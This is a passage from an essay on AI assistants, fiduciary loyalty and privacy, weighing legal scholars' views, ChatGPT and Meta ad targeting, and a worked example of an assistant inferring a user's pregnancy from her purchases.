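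This limit works poorly for a general assistant. People ask ChatGPT about their relationships, teeth and car payments, so a duty covering everything they entrust to it would cover most of their lives. An assistant could then cite loyalty as a reason to steer a user away from wine, debt or an unsuitable boyfriend, and every guess about her would give it another reason. It would be safer to limit the duty to the purpose of each conversation, so that a request for a dinner menu would call only for help with dinner.

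The argument for protecting users' interests rather than following their wishes is also weaker for an assistant than for a social network. Richards and Hartzog rely on the difficulty of knowing what users want, but an assistant's user says what she wants in ordinary language and can answer questions about it. She still cannot give instructions about an inference she does not know is possible. A sensible compromise is to use her best interests to restrict what the company does for itself, and her stated wishes to decide what the assistant does for her. The company then could not sell a guess about her health, and the assistant would not manage her diet unless she asked. Richards and Hartzog propose more specific rules on personalisation and influence in *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty* (2022).

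### Whether a company can be loyal to its users

Lina Khan and David Pozen, also legal scholars, reject Balkin's approach in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), using Facebook as their main example. In *Symposium*, a summary of the essay, they point out that Facebook's directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, and that what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders. As long as only advertisers pay the company, it has little reason to put users first.

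Khan and Pozen also deny that Facebook resembles a doctor. A doctor needs private information to treat a patient, but Facebook does not need to track people to connect them with their friends. Patients understand the basic terms of their treatment, whereas surveys suggest that over two-thirds of Facebook's users do not know that it classifies their interests and traits. They worry most that talk of loyalty will distract lawmakers from the market power and business model behind these harms.

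The comparison with a doctor is more accurate for an assistant, which gives individual advice and needs to know about a rash to say anything useful about it. The point about money depends on the company. OpenAI sells subscriptions as well as adverts, so a paying user's interests and the company's are closer than they are on Facebook. But the technologist Ben Werdmuller, in *ChatGPT knows everything about its users* (2026), objects that AI agents are products of companies that must justify enormous valuations, not trusted friends. That is a fair description, but Balkin's claim is about what companies owe people once they have invited their trust, whether or not the companies fulfil that duty.

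Richards and Hartzog reply to the point about shareholders that the law already makes companies give up profits, for example by paying a minimum wage. They think a duty to users could rank above the duty to shareholders, and that lawmakers could strengthen competition law at the same time. Daniel Solove, who made an early proposal of this kind, complains on TeachPrivacy that Khan and Pozen took the idea too literally, because he meant to adapt fiduciary law, not apply it unchanged.

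These replies show that a duty of loyalty is possible, but not that a company would keep to it when a guess about a user was worth money to someone else. Advertising is a good test of whether a company would.

### Adverts chosen from conversations

OpenAI began showing adverts to American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans on 9 February 2026. By August it had launched them in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Someone researching recipes may see an advert for a meal kit below the answer.

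*Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page from OpenAI, says that the system chooses adverts using the current conversation and basic facts such as the user's general location. If personalisation is on, it can also use her past chats, memories and reactions to earlier adverts. She can turn personalisation off, and she can view and delete the topics used to choose her adverts. OpenAI says that adverts do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers see only totals, such as the number of clicks. A free user can also avoid adverts by accepting fewer messages and losing some features.

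In Europe, the two methods have different legal grounds. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *ChatGPT-Werbung* that OpenAI's European privacy policy requires consent for personalised adverts. For adverts based on the current chat, the policy relies on "legitimate interest", a GDPR ground that does not need consent. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* also reports that OpenAI asks users to opt in before it uses their earlier activity to choose adverts.

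Cox (2026), in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*, tested ChatGPT's ad targeting by running two adverts. OpenAI let Cox describe the kinds of conversation in which they should appear. Advertisers can also target people using data from outside ChatGPT, by uploading email addresses or phone numbers that OpenAI matches to ChatGPT users. They need a list of at least 25,000 people to aim an advert at them, and can use a shorter list only to exclude people.

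Advertisers also put OpenAI's code on their own websites. Buchodi (2026) found in *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector* that this code sends OpenAI details of what visitors read, search for and buy, with an identifier tied to their ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI can therefore link a purchase to an account, but the finding does not show that ChatGPT's answers use the purchase or that OpenAI uses it to choose adverts.

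Meta offers less choice. Fortune (2025) reported that from 16 December 2025 Meta would use people's conversations with its assistant to help decide which adverts and recommendations they see, and that they could avoid this only by not using the assistant. They could still block particular topics or advertisers, according to MacRumors (2025), and Meta would use the conversations across a person's linked accounts. Meta said in a statement quoted by 9to5Mac that it does not use conversations about health, religion, politics or sexual orientation to show adverts.

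OpenAI similarly keeps adverts away from conversations about health and politics. But both limits depend on what a conversation is about, so they can miss what a model infers. A woman who asks about larger cars, quieter flats and ginger biscuits has not discussed her health, but a model might guess that she is pregnant. OpenAI's help page also does not rule out using a chat about fertility to choose an advert shown later beside a recipe.

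Under a strict duty of loyalty, a company that learns something about a user while helping her should not use it to sell advertisers access to her. Richards and Hartzog would put users' interests before those of advertisers, though they acknowledge that some people like relevant adverts. OpenAI can reply that adverts pay for a service many people could not otherwise afford, and that it keeps adverts separate from answers. This is a reasonable defence of a mattress advert below a question about mattresses, because the user can see why the advert is there and it does not reveal what else the company has concluded about her.

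The defence is weaker for an advert based on a trait a model inferred from months of conversation with a user. Labelling the advert does not show her which of her remarks led to it. If she has knowingly agreed to that kind of targeting, the company can say it is following her wishes, but a setting she never opened is poor evidence that she agreed.

### Six checks before using an inference

An assistant should first check whether using the inference serves the user's own aims. This requirement follows from loyalty, and it comes first because a use that fails it is not justified by the inference being accurate. A defender of actuarial fairness would reject it as a rule for insurers. Khan and Pozen would doubt whether a company that makes its money from advertising would apply it honestly.

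The assistant should then ask whether she would object if she knew. Samaritans could have passed the first check in good faith but would have struggled with this one, because many people did object when they found out. Anthropic's test for manipulation supports the check, as does Rumbold and Wilson's view that people keep their rights over facts they did not mean to reveal. Mainz would reject it for inferences the assistant merely draws. Wachter and Mittelstadt would say it is too weak, because people stop objecting to practices they have grown used to. The check also requires another guess about her, so the assistant should not assume she agrees when the matter is sensitive.

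The assistant should next check whether the inference is good enough for the stakes. The threshold used earlier for age prediction applies here, provided that it counts harms to the user and not to the company. Insurers don't need this check to set prices, because a prediction that is right on average protects their profits even if it is wrong about an individual customer. Passing the check would not satisfy many of the people Kiviat surveyed, because they rejected data that they knew to be predictive.

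The assistant should also consider asking her. Eidelson's account of respect supports this, because her own answer is the best evidence of how she has chosen to live. Lenders have good reason not to rely on an applicant's word, but few users gain by misleading their own assistant, except perhaps about their age. Users who want an assistant to work things out for itself are the most likely to object, because they would find constant questions tiresome.

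The person an inference is about should be able to see it and correct it. Vredenburgh's argument about speaking up for oneself and Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's argument about recourse both support this. Companies may object that people will game any inference they can see. That is a serious objection for loans and age limits, but people have no motive to game their own restaurant recommendations.

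Finally, the inference should stay in the setting where she supplied the evidence for it, which is Nissenbaum's principle. *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* (Ogbogu, 2026) illustrates it with a patient who can appropriately tell her doctor about an illness but not her employer. Thomson would reject the check if the patient had waived her right to privacy, and Mainz would not apply it to inferring alone. The check is harder for an assistant to apply because a user may discuss her illness and her job in the same window. The purpose of each conversation is again a better guide to the setting than the app. For example, what she wrote about a miscarriage should not affect the tone of her job application a month later.

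An assistant does not need to pass every check for every small adaptation, since asking permission to define a technical term would waste her time. But if using an inference does not serve her aims, or takes it into another setting, the assistant should stop unless she has agreed.

### An assistant that suspects a pregnancy

Suppose a woman has connected her assistant to her shopping account. She has recently begun writing to the assistant at five in the morning, ordered ginger tablets and unscented soap, and cancelled her monthly wine delivery. None of this is unusual, and she has said nothing about a pregnancy.

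In these invented figures, 40 of every 1,000 women like her are pregnant. The combination of signs appears in 18 of those 40 and in 12 of the other 960. Of the 30 women who show it, 18 are pregnant, so the assistant can be 60% confident that she is pregnant. The other 12 might be ill, shopping for a sister or giving up alcohol, and one of them may have had a miscarriage last week, after placing the orders.

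| Action | Does it serve her aims? | Would she object if she knew? | Is 60% enough? | Can she see and correct it? | Does it stay in its setting? | Better course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop a wine suggestion | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes, because little is at stake | No | Yes | Suggest drinks with and without alcohol |
| Change health advice without saying so | Only if the guess is right | Probably | No | No | Yes | Give everyone the warning |
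| Ask whether she is pregnant | Perhaps | Perhaps | Depends on who might see the question | Yes | Yes | Ask all users an open question |
| Show her adverts for prams | Mostly the advertiser's | Probably | Not for her | Partly | No | Use only the current topic, unless she has opted in |
| Tell an insurer | No | Yes | No, and certainty would not help | No | No | Leave the matter to her |

Leaving out the wine is where loyalty most easily becomes paternalism, even though a wrong guess seems to lose the user only a suggestion for a bottle. She may be choosing wine for her guests, and if she is pregnant, she can decide for herself what to drink. Offering both a wine and something without alcohol serves every user who asks for a menu, without the assistant having to guess anything.

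Health advice has higher stakes. Suppose she asks what to take for a headache. Some common painkillers are unsuitable during pregnancy, and an assistant that guesses she is pregnant might leave them out without saying why. The 12 women who are not pregnant would lose a useful option. The 18 who are pregnant would not learn that any of these tablets they already have at home could be harmful, so the silent change would fail even when the guess was right. The 22 pregnant women who did not show the signs would get no protection.

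A sentence telling anyone who is or might be pregnant which painkillers to avoid would help all 40. If leaving it out is 99 times as bad for a pregnant woman as reading it is for anyone else, the assistant should include it whenever the chance of pregnancy is above 1%. The chance is already 4% before the assistant looks at her shopping, so it has no reason to look. The same is true wherever a warning does little harm to people who don't need it and missing it is dangerous for those who do.

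An advertiser would be happy with 60% accuracy because an unwanted advert costs it very little, but most of the harm from a mistake falls on the woman who has just miscarried. Even a correct guess can do harm. An advert for prams on a shared tablet may reveal a woman's pregnancy to her partner or parents before she tells them, as the American retailer's offers could. Asking her to confirm the pregnancy would not solve the problem, because the main objection is not about accuracy.

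Telling an insurer would be a plain breach of confidence. Even if actuarial fairness entitled the insurer to the information, that would be at most a reason for the insurer to ask her, where the law allows it, not for her assistant to volunteer a guess. If she asks the assistant to fill in an application that includes a question about pregnancy, it should leave that answer to her, though loyalty does not require it to help her lie.

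### When the question gives the guess away

In the pregnancy case, asking can hurt the user, whereas in most of the earlier cases it was the respectful alternative to guessing. The question "Are you pregnant?" reveals to the user that something in her behaviour suggested it. She may be hiding the pregnancy from someone who can read her screen, or she may not have suspected it herself. If she has been trying to conceive for years, the question may be painful.

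The assistant could ask something more neutral, such as whether there is anything she cannot eat or drink. But if it asks only women it suspects of being pregnant, the question still reflects that guess, and a user who compared notes with friends might work that out. Using a question about food to secretly test whether she is pregnant would also fall under the exception that Mainz makes for information obtained by deception.

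The assistant can avoid this by asking the question of everyone it plans a menu for, and using the answer only for the menu. If she then mentions a pregnancy, she has chosen to share it. If she asks whether the assistant had already guessed, it should tell her that it had and, as far as it can, name the purchases that suggested it. She could then disconnect her shopping account, which she might not otherwise have thought to do.

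### In an emergency

Suppose she writes that she has a sharp pain in her abdomen, her shoulder hurts and she feels faint. These can be signs of a pregnancy growing outside the womb, which can cause dangerous internal bleeding. The assistant should tell her to call an ambulance at once, and to tell the staff if there is any chance that she is pregnant. It should not withhold this advice to avoid revealing a guess. The advice depends on her symptoms, though, rather than her shopping, and the assistant should give it to any woman who describes them and might be pregnant.

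The guess could matter more if she stopped replying and the assistant could call for help. The assistant would then have to give the ambulance service her location and symptoms without her agreement. It could also mention a possible pregnancy, as long as it made clear that this was a guess from her purchases, because the information might affect her treatment. Telling paramedics is close to what European data protection law allows in order to protect someone's life, and few people would object afterwards. Mainz and Nissenbaum could both accept it, since it serves her and the information goes to people whose job is to treat her.

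The same emergency would not justify telling her husband, mother or employer about the pregnancy. If the assistant had to contact a relative, it could say that she was unwell and where she was. Once she had recovered, it should tell her exactly what it had disclosed and to whom, so she could correct the hospital's record if the guess was wrong.
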